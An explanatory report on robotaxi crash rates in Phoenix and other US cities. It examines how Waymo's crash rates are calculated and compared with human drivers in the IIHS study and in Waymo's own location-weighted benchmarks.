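# Robotaxi crash rates in Phoenix compared with other US cities

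## The October 2026 report and how crash rates are calculated

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi with no human driver in the car. Phoenix has had a public robotaxi service since 2020, and robotaxis have covered more miles there than in any other US city with published figures. Researchers judge their safety mainly by the crash rate, which is the number of vehicles in crashes per million miles driven, regardless of fault. They compare it with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers in the same area.

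On October 1, 2026, the Phoenix television station ABC15 published Garrett Archer's *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (2026). In the summary below the headline, Archer adds that robotaxis are safer than human drivers and that Phoenix "is where that gap is widest". He names Waymo as an operator and Tesla as one that will follow "soon". Waymo is the largest robotaxi company, while Tesla was still testing driverless vehicles in July (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The published crash rates for Phoenix robotaxis are all Waymo's.

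Archer credits the second claim to "a new study" but gives no author or title in the summary. Of two candidates, the better match is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), though this is an inference. That July 2026 study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research body that US car insurers fund, puts Phoenix first on both counts. The other candidate is a set of safety figures that Waymo issued shortly before the ABC15 story and that Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) covered in September. Those figures fit the summary less well because the gap is not widest in Phoenix on any of the four outcomes that Waymo charts by city.

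### Two separate claims

The city with the lowest robotaxi crash rate does not necessarily have the widest gap between robotaxis and human drivers, as two invented cities can illustrate. Crash rates here count vehicles in crashes per million miles.

| | Robotaxis | Human drivers | Robotaxi rate lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| City B | 2 | 10 | 80% |

City A has the lowest robotaxi crash rate. City B's robotaxis crash twice as often, but City B has the widest gap between robotaxis and human drivers because its human drivers crash much more often than City A's. If City A's human drivers got worse and reached 12 crashes per million miles, its gap would rise to 92% and it would lead on both measures, even though its robotaxis drove exactly as before.

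Neither measure isolates the quality of the automated driving. A low robotaxi crash rate may partly reflect easier streets. Dense parts of cities generally have higher crash rates than sparse ones, so the same car with the same software could have different rates in two places. Comparing robotaxis with local human drivers removes much of that difference, since both drive on the same streets, but the result then also depends on how well the local humans drive and how many of their crashes appear in official records.

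### Waymo in Phoenix and the other measured cities

Waymo started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Its driverless service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020. San Francisco followed two years later and Los Angeles a year after that, while Austin got a limited service in 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The cars are Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without human supervision within set places and conditions.

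The Phoenix service was tiny for its first three years. Waymo uses the term "rider-only" for miles driven with no human in the driver's seat, with or without a passenger. Phoenix had 0.074 million of these miles in 2020, 0.328 million in 2021 and 0.454 million in 2022, then 6.52 million in 2023 and 20.9 million in 2024. San Francisco's total rose from 0.07 million in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, and Los Angeles's rose from 0.14 million in 2023 to 5.03 million in 2024. Austin had only about half a million in 2024.

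Waymo's safety data page reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Phoenix accounts for 92.1 million of them, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82.4 million, Los Angeles for 67.1 million, Austin for 21.1 million and Atlanta for 8.6 million. More than two thirds of the Phoenix miles date from 2025 and the first half of 2026. The IIHS study stops at the end of 2024, so it and Waymo's page cover mostly different driving, even in the same city.

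Coming first among "major US cities" in the ABC15 headline means coming first among four or five robotaxi markets. The IIHS study has rates for four cities, and Waymo's page adds Atlanta as a fifth. Neither includes New York or Chicago. WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026) mentions that Waymo is expanding into Orlando and other places, but the company charts results only for cities where it has driven enough miles for a statistical comparison.

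### The formula

The calculation itself is a single division:

crash rate = (vehicles in crashes ÷ miles driven) × 1,000,000

In the IIHS figures for Phoenix, Waymo's driverless cars had 31 police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, meaning crashes that the researchers judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The cars drove 28.2 million miles, so their rate was 31 divided by 28.2, or 1.10 per million miles. Among human drivers in the Phoenix area, 441,193 vehicles were in police-reported crashes over about 95.2 billion miles, or 4.63 per million miles. Dividing Waymo's rate by the human rate gives a rate ratio of 0.24, meaning Waymo's rate was 76% lower.

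Crash rates are simple to calculate, but the mileage they require is hard to get. David Kidd, who co-wrote the study, called the mileage "the most challenging part" in an interview for KJZZ's *Study shows Waymos get in 68% fewer crashes than humans* (2026). The federal government does not require companies to disclose how far their automated vehicles travel. Waymo does so voluntarily, which makes it possible to calculate its crash rate.

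Some people invert the crash rate and report miles per crash. Waymo's Phoenix cars drove about 909,000 miles per police-reportable crash, and human drivers about 216,000 miles per police-reported crash. Miles per crash is a vivid figure, but it makes comparisons harder to interpret. Waymo illustrates this with an example from a set of research guidelines, in which one automated fleet drives 1 million miles per crash against a human benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both fleets exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

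### Why a growing fleet needs rates

Waymo's crash count in Los Angeles rose while its crash rate fell, so the count alone can mislead. Waymo had 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026), which draws on the Los Angeles Times and a crash dashboard that the researcher Matthew Raifman and colleagues built on government data. By October 5, 2026, the year's count was 186, a pace of roughly 240 for the full year. Over the same period, the fleet grew faster than the number of crashes, and the rate fell from 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to under 6 in 2026.

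Waymo prefers to draw attention to the falling crash rate, as Song (2026) observed in *Waymo Robotaxi*, a Korea Daily article on the same figures. The company has an obvious interest in doing so, but its point is sound because the rate measures the risk per mile, while the count also depends on the size of the fleet. A fire chief would still need the count to plan for the number of robotaxi crashes the city will have to attend next year.

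The starting rate of 57 crashes per million miles may be unreliable, though, because Waymo drove only about 0.14 million driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2023. If the dashboard used that mileage, the rate represents about eight crashes, and a few more or fewer would have changed it substantially. Early rates from small fleets are unstable, so part of this steep fall may be chance.

Crash rates also depend on what counts as a crash. Dividing the 69 Los Angeles crashes of 2024 by Waymo's 5.03 million driverless miles gives roughly 14 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS give 1.19 for the same city and year. The two figures may not cover exactly the same area or kinds of operation, but most of the difference comes from which crashes each includes. The dashboard includes very minor contacts, and the robotaxi was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes of 2026. Teoh and colleagues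 counted only crashes that a person would have reported to the police.

### Counting vehicles rather than crashes

Comparing crashed robotaxis with human crashes, instead of with crashed human-driven cars, can make the result wrong by a factor of nearly two, even when both counts use the same definition of a crash.

Waymo illustrates the problem with two human drivers who each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. But both vehicles crashed, so the rate for each driver is 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, the company also records 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing that figure with the 0.5 makes the robotaxi appear to crash twice as often as the human drivers, even though its rate per vehicle is the same as theirs.

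This mistake is easy to make because official summaries often give the number of crashes rather than the number of vehicles in them. In 2022, US police reports recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Only the rate of crashed vehicles is a fair comparison for a robotaxi fleet. A fleet with a rate of 2.5 per million miles would look better than human drivers by that measure, but worse if its rate were compared with the 1.9 crashes.

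Counting vehicles also means including those that were not at fault. If a human driver runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi, the robotaxi is counted. The human benchmark also counts both cars in a collision, even when only one driver caused it. The rate therefore measures how often a vehicle is in a crash, which depends partly on other road users.

Injured people per mile is another possible measure, and it reflects the harm that crashes do more closely. But as a robotaxi fleet grows, more of its crashes will involve two robotaxis, so the same number of injured people is spread over more robotaxi miles and the rate gradually falls with no change in how often the cars crash. Nobody can calculate this rate from the federal crash reports, because they also give only the worst injury in each crash and not the number of people hurt.

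### Two kinds of crash record

Robotaxi crashes and human crashes are reported to researchers through different channels, and companies and researchers don't account for the differences in the same way. As a result, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), the field has no common standard for safety claims.

Robotaxi crash data comes mainly from reports required by the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued in 2021. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems or the more advanced kinds of driver assistance. For a Level 4 vehicle, this requirement applies if the automation was on at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. Each report combines coded entries, such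 as the worst injury, with a written account of what happened.

NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, so it required companies to report practically any physical contact until an amendment raised the threshold in June 2025. In one reported incident, a car scraped its underside while turning left into a parking lot. Such events are useful to engineers looking for faults, but including them makes a robotaxi crash rate look much too high when compared with a human rate that leaves out similar scrapes.

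Researchers usually take the crash rate for human drivers from state databases of police reports, which include a crash only if someone told the police and an officer filed a report. By law, drivers generally must report a crash only if it injures someone or causes damage above a set amount, which varies by state but is typically $1,000. The databases also tend to omit crashes on private property, such as parking lots and driveways. They don't count a properly parked car that gets hit as a crashed vehicle, so Waymo removes its own parked cars from the comparison.

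Many crashes that drivers should report never reach the police, in some cases because drivers fear higher insurance premiums. The usual estimates of underreporting, from a 2023 NHTSA study by Blincoe and colleagues, are about 60% for crashes with only property damage and 32% for crashes with injuries. If 32% of injury crashes are missing, the police record 68 of every 100, so the true number is about 1.5 times the recorded one. For property-damage crashes, 60% underreporting makes the true number 2.5 times the recorded one. Waymo's page also gives a figure of 69.7% for property-damage crashes, which would raise that multiplier to 3.3. The human benchmark for minor crashes can therefore shift by about a third depending on which estimate a researcher uses. The injury estimate varies less, which is one reason to put more trust in comparisons of injury crashes.

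Both distortions make robotaxis look worse compared with human drivers, because the robotaxi record includes many trivial contacts and the human record lacks many real crashes. Researchers can correct for this by adding an estimate of the missing human crashes or by discarding the robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported. Waymo uses the first method for injury crashes, raising the human figure to allow for the missing 32%, and the IIHS researchers used the second.

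The first correction is particularly weak for ranking cities. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges evidence that underreporting varies from place to place. The correction therefore raises the human benchmark by the same proportion in Phoenix as in San Francisco. If drivers in one of those cities are more likely to call the police than drivers in the other, that difference will still widen or narrow the measured gap between robotaxis and humans.

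## The insurance institute's study of federal crash reports

Teoh and colleagues read the federal reports on automated vehicles and excluded incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. This left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars from July 2021 to December 2024, about a third as many per mile as human drivers had in the same cities. The result depends heavily on which crashes they kept.

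### From 1,692 records to 736 crashes

The authors started with 1,692 records filed under the Standing General Order. Many described the same event, because companies send updates and two companies sometimes have to report one crash. General Motors and Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned, each filed a report for every Cruise incident. Waymo and its test-driver contractor did the same for crashes with a test driver on board. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents, though the authors acknowledge they may not always have kept the best record of each.

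They then discarded 239 incidents, about a quarter. In 88 of these the vehicle was off the public road, for example in a parking garage or a hotel driveway. In 107 a human was driving, and 76 were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris or a parking gate coming down on it. Some incidents fell into more than one of these groups. They also dropped two reports whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 crashes.

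The rule about human driving could have hidden some failures of the automation. A test driver who sees a collision coming will often grab the wheel, so a human may be in control at impact even though the automation caused the problem. Teoh and colleagues kept crashes in which the human had taken over only to avoid an imminent collision. This exception matters for the 736 but not for Waymo's driverless cars, which have nobody in the driver's seat.

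### How the authors judged each crash

For each crash, the authors read the narrative the company had filed. They then answered yes, maybe or no to whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known name on its sides. At least two of the three authors had to agree on each answer, and all three discussed the cases where they could not agree.

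A fixed repair-cost threshold would have been simpler, since state reporting laws use one, but unfair to robotaxis. Their sensors are expensive and exposed, so a light knock can cost more than $1,000 to repair. It can also leave the car unable to drive itself, so the company sends a tow truck for a car that a human could have driven home. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system), found evidence of such tows in a larger set of the same federal reports, which covers crashes up to August 2026. In 791 crashes a tow truck took only the automated vehicle, compared with 159 in which it took the other party's. Automated vehicles are usually standing still when another vehicle hits them, so damage alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

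Teoh and colleagues therefore considered the kind of impact, the damage, the likely reason for any tow and the type of injury. They always counted a crash as police-reportable if an airbag had deployed, because that indicates a harder impact and airbags are expensive to replace. They judged a police report unlikely if someone complained of pain but left the scene.

The researchers judged that 80 crashes were police-reportable, 79 might be and 577 were not. They treated "maybe" as "yes" throughout, so 159 crashes, or 22%, counted as police-reportable. The share rose with the speed of the automated vehicle, from 14% when it was stopped to 55% at 45 mph or more. It was 7% for backing crashes and 72% for T-bone crashes, in which the front of one vehicle hits the side of another. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if more severe crashes were more likely to be classified as police-reportable.

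Of the 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies. Only Waymo had published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. In 25 of Waymo's 89 crashes, the car was not in driverless operation, which left 64 driverless crashes.

### The human benchmark

The data on human-driver crashes came from police-report databases in Arizona, California and Texas. The researchers kept only crashes inside the US Census Bureau's boundaries for the urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. California's records often lacked map coordinates, so for those the researchers matched city and region names as closely as they could. To calculate crash rates, they used the Federal Highway Administration's figures for miles driven in each urban area by type of road. The comparison covers four years in Phoenix (2021 to 2024), three in San Francisco, two in Los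 Angeles and one in Austin, because Waymo's driverless cars reached the other cities later.

The researchers removed interstates and freeways from both the human crashes and the human miles, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use those roads at the time. Interstates are the safest US roads per mile, according to IIHS's *Robot cars won't retire crash-test dummies anytime soon* (2016), so including them would have lowered the human crash rate and tilted the comparison in favour of human drivers. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objected that the absence of highway driving skews Waymo's numbers, but the human benchmark also excludes freeway driving.

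The match is still imperfect. Waymo's service areas were smaller than the urban areas around them. In the San Francisco region, for example, its driverless cars kept roughly to the city, while the human data also cover Oakland and other surrounding places. If those places have lower crash rates than the dense city centre, the benchmark is too low and Waymo looks worse than it should. But the human miles also include more fast roads. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human crashes, although the limit was unknown for about a quarter of the human crashes. The data do not show whether these differences cancel out.

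Teoh and colleagues calculated the human benchmark by adding up the human crashes in all the cities and dividing by the total human miles. This gives Los Angeles about 41% of the weight, although only 10% of Waymo's miles were there. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage would lower the benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84 crashes per million miles and reduce Waymo's advantage from 68% to 67%.

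### Results for all crashes

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Among human-driven vehicles, 901,525 were in police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance.

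The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.25 to 0.40. It is the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the number of crashes observed, and it means a crash rate between 60% and 75% lower than the human one. When one count is far smaller than the other, a standard approximation for the two ends of the interval is:

rate ratio ÷ e^(1.96/√n) and rate ratio × e^(1.96/√n)

Here n is the smaller crash count, Waymo's 64, and the formula reproduces the published interval. The formula omits the human drivers' count because that count is so large that it adds almost no uncertainty.

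The 64 Waymo crashes are enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the overall gap, but often too few when divided by type. Jalopnik doubted the result partly because it compares a small number of robotaxi crashes with millions of human ones. The large human sample only makes the benchmark more precise, and the interval already accounts for the uncertainty from having few Waymo crashes.

### Results by type of crash

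The table gives the main results by crash type. Expected crashes are the human rate for each type multiplied by Waymo's 50 million miles. The rows overlap, so they do not add up to the total.

| | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Injury crashes | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
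| Single-vehicle crashes | 4 | 27 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being rear-ended | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| T-bone and angle crashes | 23 | 59 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipes | 9 | 39 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| Crashes with a pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Crashes with a bicyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's largest advantage is in rear-ending other vehicles, which it does at a rate 91% lower than the human rate. The two rear-end rows cover only two-vehicle crashes. Each crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the human rate is the same in both rows. Waymo's figures are very uneven, at 2 for striking and 13 for being struck.

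The same imbalance appears in the minor crashes that Teoh and colleagues excluded. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) presented an NHTSA staff analysis of 1,493 federal reports, not filtered by severity. In 256 of 262 rear-end crashes involving vehicles with no safety driver, the other vehicle ran into the automated one.

Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, though the interval for the ratio of the two rates just includes 1, so there may be no real difference. If robotaxis surprised the drivers behind them by braking often enough to matter, as the figures above might suggest, they would be rear-ended more often per mile than ordinary cars. The data give little support to the idea that Waymo's cars attract many more of these crashes.

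The rear-end results are weakened by the authors' reliance on narratives written by the companies to decide which vehicle struck the other. Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read these narratives and compared its answers with the points of contact that the companies had entered separately. In 26 crashes the contact points showed that the automated vehicle struck the other, but the model recognised only 7 of these, seemingly because of how the narratives were worded. When Jang relied on the contact points instead, automated vehicles in the more severe rear-end crashes were still about eight times as likely to be struck as to strike, whereas human drivers are equally likely to do either. Relying on the narratives may therefore misclassify individual crashes, but it did not create the overall pattern.

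The researchers also judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. It was stopped in 28 of them. This judgment, too, is based on Waymo's own accounts, and the study has no equivalent figure for human drivers.

Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers. The institute counted 14 injury crashes among Waymo's 64 crashes, leaving out seven with an unknown injury level. Counting all seven as injury crashes, but none of the unknown human cases, would still leave Waymo's rate about 72% lower. Part of the gap exists because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside to be hurt.

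No company, including Waymo, reported a fatal crash in the federal data for the period. This is weak evidence about Waymo's risk of fatal crashes, because at the human rate only about 1.1 vehicles would be expected to be in fatal crashes over 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of recording none.

### Cyclists and driving in the dark

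Waymo's rate of crashes with bicyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, the least favourable result in the table. It is based on three crashes, where the human rate would predict two or three. The interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high, so these data cannot show whether Waymo is better or worse than human drivers around cyclists. The Autopian's *Waymo report suggests automated vehicles are better at avoiding crashes than humans* recounts that Waymo's own study, which covered 56.7 million miles of mostly the same driving, found 82% fewer crashes that injured cyclists. That study counted injuries and used a different human benchmark, so the two results need not conflict.

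Waymo had five crashes involving cyclists, pedestrians or motorcyclists, against about nine expected, a ratio of 0.54. The interval around that ratio still includes no difference. The study's strong overall result therefore mostly reflects collisions between vehicles and is weaker evidence about these groups.

The other result that looks bad for Waymo is that 41% of its 64 crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human crashes. These are shares of crashes, not rates. If Waymo's cars did 41% of their driving in the dark, their crash rate would be the same by night as by day. Neither Waymo nor the Federal Highway Administration publishes the mileage data needed to check this.

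Waymo had 26 crashes in the dark, or 0.52 for every million miles it drove at any hour. Human drivers had 1.09, about twice as many. Waymo's cars could be more dangerous than human drivers in the dark only if the share of their driving done in the dark were less than half the human share, which would be surprising for a taxi service. The gap between Waymo and human drivers may still be narrower at night than in daylight.

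### Whether the coding can be trusted

These results depend on the authors' judgment of what a reasonable person would report, and they call this subjectivity perhaps the study's chief limitation. The crash reports add to it because companies had redacted parts of nearly all the narratives and the whole of some, and often described damage vaguely. In a comment letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) gave the example of "minor damage", which sometimes clearly meant a scratched bumper and sometimes seemed to mean something like a broken rear windshield.

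The three coders also knew that every vehicle they were judging was automated. They asked their question only about those vehicles because the police databases already show which human crashes were reported. The paper does not say how often the coders initially agreed. A direct test would be to give them descriptions of human crashes and see how often they correctly guessed which ones the drivers had reported.

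Teoh and colleagues reply that they counted every "maybe" as a "yes", which raises Waymo's crash rate. If they had included only the 25 driverless crashes they were confident about, Waymo's rate would have been 88% below the human rate. They also point out that studies with other methods reached similar results. The agreement is reassuring, although Waymo's own staff carried out several of those studies.

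As further evidence for their coding, the authors compared it with the federal reports' notes on police involvement, such as notes that a police agency was investigating. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes coded "no", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes". This steady rise shows that the coding has some validity. The authors also suggest that the true level of police reporting may be even lower than their coding implies, which would mean their method is biased against robotaxis.

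That conclusion does not follow from the percentages. The "no" group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes. Adding the other two groups brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 that the authors counted. Police involvement is an imperfect guide, since officers may take more interest in a robotaxi than in an ordinary car, and their attendance does not always lead to a crash report. If anything, though, the total suggests that the authors may have left out too many crashes.

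Jang's work is a useful outside check because it applied a written rule to the same federal narratives. In a selection of crashes meant to match the IIHS sample, the language model classified 26.8% as police-reportable or possibly so, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. Police were again involved more often in crashes rated "maybe" than in those rated "no", and most often in those rated "yes". In Jang's larger selection for 2021 to 2024, the police-reportable or possibly reportable share was 35.6%, or 295 of 828 crashes.

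Jang's rule was broader in some respects. It counted any crash in which a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or scooter rider, while Teoh and colleagues judged 54 of the 69 crashes with such people too minor to report. The model was not fully reliable. In tests, its output changed in about 18% of cases after an edit that was irrelevant under the rule. It also missed crashes because companies had left important facts out of the narratives. For example, the narrative did not mention the airbag in 18% of the crashes with an airbag deployment, and the model's output was "no". Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by also using the separate airbag entry in the federal data.

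The next table shows how much Waymo's result changes under different assumptions. Each row compares a possible number of driverless Waymo crashes with the human rate of 4.06. The rows based on Jang's shares and on police involvement are rough, because they apply proportions for all companies to Waymo alone.

| Assumption | Waymo crashes | Crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
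| Only crashes coded "yes" | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe", as published | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Raised to match Jang's 26.8% | 79 | 1.59 | 61% lower |
| Crashes with police involvement | 83 | 1.65 | 59% lower |
| Raised in line with Jang's 295 crashes | 119 | 2.38 | 41% lower |
| Number needed to equal the human rate | 203 | 4.06 | Equal |

Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the authors had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 driverless crashes they coded "no", or 45%. Errors on that scale are hard to believe, but smaller ones are quite possible. The published interval does not account for such errors, because it allows only for chance in the number of crashes. Waymo's crash rate was very probably well below the human rate, but the reduction could be smaller than 60%, the lower end of that interval.

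Teoh and colleagues may have excluded somewhat too many injury crashes, which would favor the automated vehicles. Across all companies, the federal reports recorded a minor, moderate or serious injury in 75 of the 736 crashes. The researchers judged 34 of these (45%) not police-reportable, including three with a moderate injury. By comparison, human drivers leave an estimated 32% of injury crashes unreported nationally. If the researchers excluded the same 45% of driverless Waymo's injury crashes, the full number would be about 26 instead of 14. Even with all 26 included, Waymo's injury crash rate would be roughly 65% below the human rate.

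The paper's sensitivity analyses vary parts of the method to see whether the result changes, but they do not test the coding. One left out 2021, because the federal crash reports begin in July of that year while the human data cover all of it. Others dealt with sudden changes in the federal mileage figures for 2024. The authors report that none of these affected their conclusions. They also mention a test of Arizona's lower damage threshold for police reports, but do not give its result.

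IIHS paid for the study, and none of its authors work for Waymo, but Teoh and Kidd have worked with the company before. Teoh also helped write *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for studies of this kind, with a group that included staff from Waymo, Cruise and the insurer Swiss Re. The checklist describes narrative coding as a subjective method for cases where objective measures, such as airbag deployment, are unavailable. It also advises researchers to underestimate the safety of automated vehicles when they cannot remove a bias, which is why Teoh and colleagues counted the "maybe" cases.

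The study's authors draw a fairly narrow conclusion. In remarks that Claims Journal (2026) published, Teoh said it was fair to say that Waymo's cars have lower crash rates than humans where they operate, and that there are many other ways to measure safety. Crash counts don't include some problems robotaxis cause. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists cars that parked in bike lanes, passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles.

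### The 2017 study of Google's cars

Teoh and Kidd had used an earlier version of the method in a 2017 study of the Google cars that preceded Waymo. In that study they asked whether each crash met the legal threshold for a police report, and they had no "maybe" category. In 2026 they asked whether a person would actually have reported the crash, which also allowed for drivers who ignore the law.

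IIHS had described the early results in November 2016. Google had reported 10 crashes to California officials, and the researchers judged three of them comparable to human crashes in police records. This gave a rate of 2.19 crashes per million miles, against 5.99 for human drivers in Mountain View, where Google tested the cars. Google's rate was about 63% lower, close to the 68% difference in the 2026 study, but three crashes were too few to establish a difference. The formula above gives an interval of about 0.12 to 1.13 for the ratio of the two rates, which includes 1, or no difference.

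The result also depended on which human drivers Google's cars were compared with. The police-reported crash rate across California was 1.92 per million miles, so the same three crashes made the cars look much safer than drivers in Mountain View but slightly less safe than drivers statewide.

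## Waymo's own comparison with local human drivers

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same counties, giving most weight to the districts where its cars drive most. On September 24, 2026, Waymo (2026) announced results for its 271.3 million driverless miles through June, and it had released nothing newer by late November. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than local human drivers. The comparison covers only surface streets because the fleet has driven too little on freeways for a separate freeway comparison.

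Part of that 82% comes from two adjustments that raise the human crash rate. Both are reasonable, and without them the gap would still be roughly 66%.

### Four outcomes

Waymo starts from the same federal crash reports as Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, but it selects crashes using four outcomes defined on its safety data page. This avoids having to judge whether a driver would have called the police.

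The broadest category is any reported injury to anyone in the crash, inside or outside the Waymo. It includes injuries of unknown severity if the written account mentions them. In release notes for the data, Waymo (2025) describes a borderline case in which a rider fell off a minibike and the empty bike tumbled into the Waymo's lane. The rider's injuries came from the fall, but Waymo counted the crash because a police database would have counted it.

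The two airbag outcomes are crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle and crashes in which one inflated in the Waymo itself. The federal form covers only the Waymo and the vehicle it collided with, so Waymo's staff also check video for inflated airbags in a third vehicle.

For the last outcome, serious injury or worse, Waymo requests the police report on every crash that the federal data list as serious or fatal. It counts the crash if the officer recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. It does not yet count crashes whose police reports have not arrived.

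### The human benchmark

The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for each county. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) develops the method using 2021 data. The table follows its calculation for Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix.

| Maricopa County, 2021 | Crashed vehicles | Million miles | Rate |
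|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles, all roads | 168,985 | 41,291 | 4.09 |
| Passenger vehicles, all roads | 155,390 | 37,537 | 4.14 |
| Passenger vehicles, surface streets | 110,207 | 24,224 | 4.55 |
| Those in crashes with a reported injury | 31,210 | 24,224 | 1.29 |
| The same, corrected for underreporting | 45,546 | 24,224 | 1.88 |

Leaving out freeways raised the overall rate by 10% in Maricopa County and by 34% in San Francisco. The last row applies the 32% correction for unreported injury crashes.

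Waymo applies this correction only to the injury outcome. Nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported, so Waymo uses uncorrected police figures for airbags and serious injuries. The injury figure already allows for unreported crashes, although a Carscoops article on the September results suggested that they were one reason robotaxis are probably even safer than the figures show.

The argument does apply to the other outcomes. Nationally, about 6% of seriously injured people are missing from police records. The share may be much larger in San Francisco, where a city study cited by Scanlon and colleagues found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants in hospital records. The two studies define severity differently, but on either figure, Waymo's estimate of the serious-injury rate for human drivers is probably too low, which makes its own cars look worse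 by comparison.

The human data are also older than most of Waymo's driving. The download files in the September 2025 release label the benchmark as 2022, whereas Teoh and colleagues matched human and robotaxi crashes by year. Any change in human crash rates since 2022 would shift Waymo's result, though no plausible change could explain an 82% gap.

### Weighting by location

A countywide rate can be a poor standard for a taxi fleet, because taxis go where passengers are. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, developed a correction that Waymo adopted in October 2024. It divides each area into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there:

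weighted benchmark = sum of (share of Waymo's miles in each cell × human crash rate in that cell)

An invented city with two districts shows the effect.

| | Human crashed vehicles | Human miles (millions) | Human rate | Share of Waymo's miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky district | 120 | 20 | 6 | 70% |
| Quiet district | 160 | 80 | 2 | 30% |
| Whole city | 280 | 100 | 2.8 | 100% |

The ordinary benchmark is 2.8 crashes per million miles, because human drivers do most of their driving in the quiet district. The weighted benchmark is 0.7 × 6 plus 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. If Waymo's cars had 1.2 crashes per million miles, the same rate would be 57% below the ordinary benchmark and 75% below the weighted one.

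The actual effect was smaller when Waymo introduced the weighting, which raised the human rate by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes. The weighting makes sense because a car that drives mostly downtown should not be judged against a rate set mainly in the suburbs. But it cannot show whether Waymo uses the safer or the more dangerous streets within a cell.

It also doesn't account for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Chen and colleagues found that crash rates are generally higher late at night. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at those hours than other cars do, the benchmark is still too low.

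### Results for all cities combined

The next table gives the combined results, with crash counts calculated from Waymo's published percentages, rates and mileage. For the third outcome, the figure for human drivers counts cars whose own airbag inflated.

| | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
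| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag in the Waymo | 13 | 286 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes, because human drivers there have such a high injury crash rate. The combined 82% is therefore a poor guide to Phoenix, where the gap between Waymo and human drivers is smaller.

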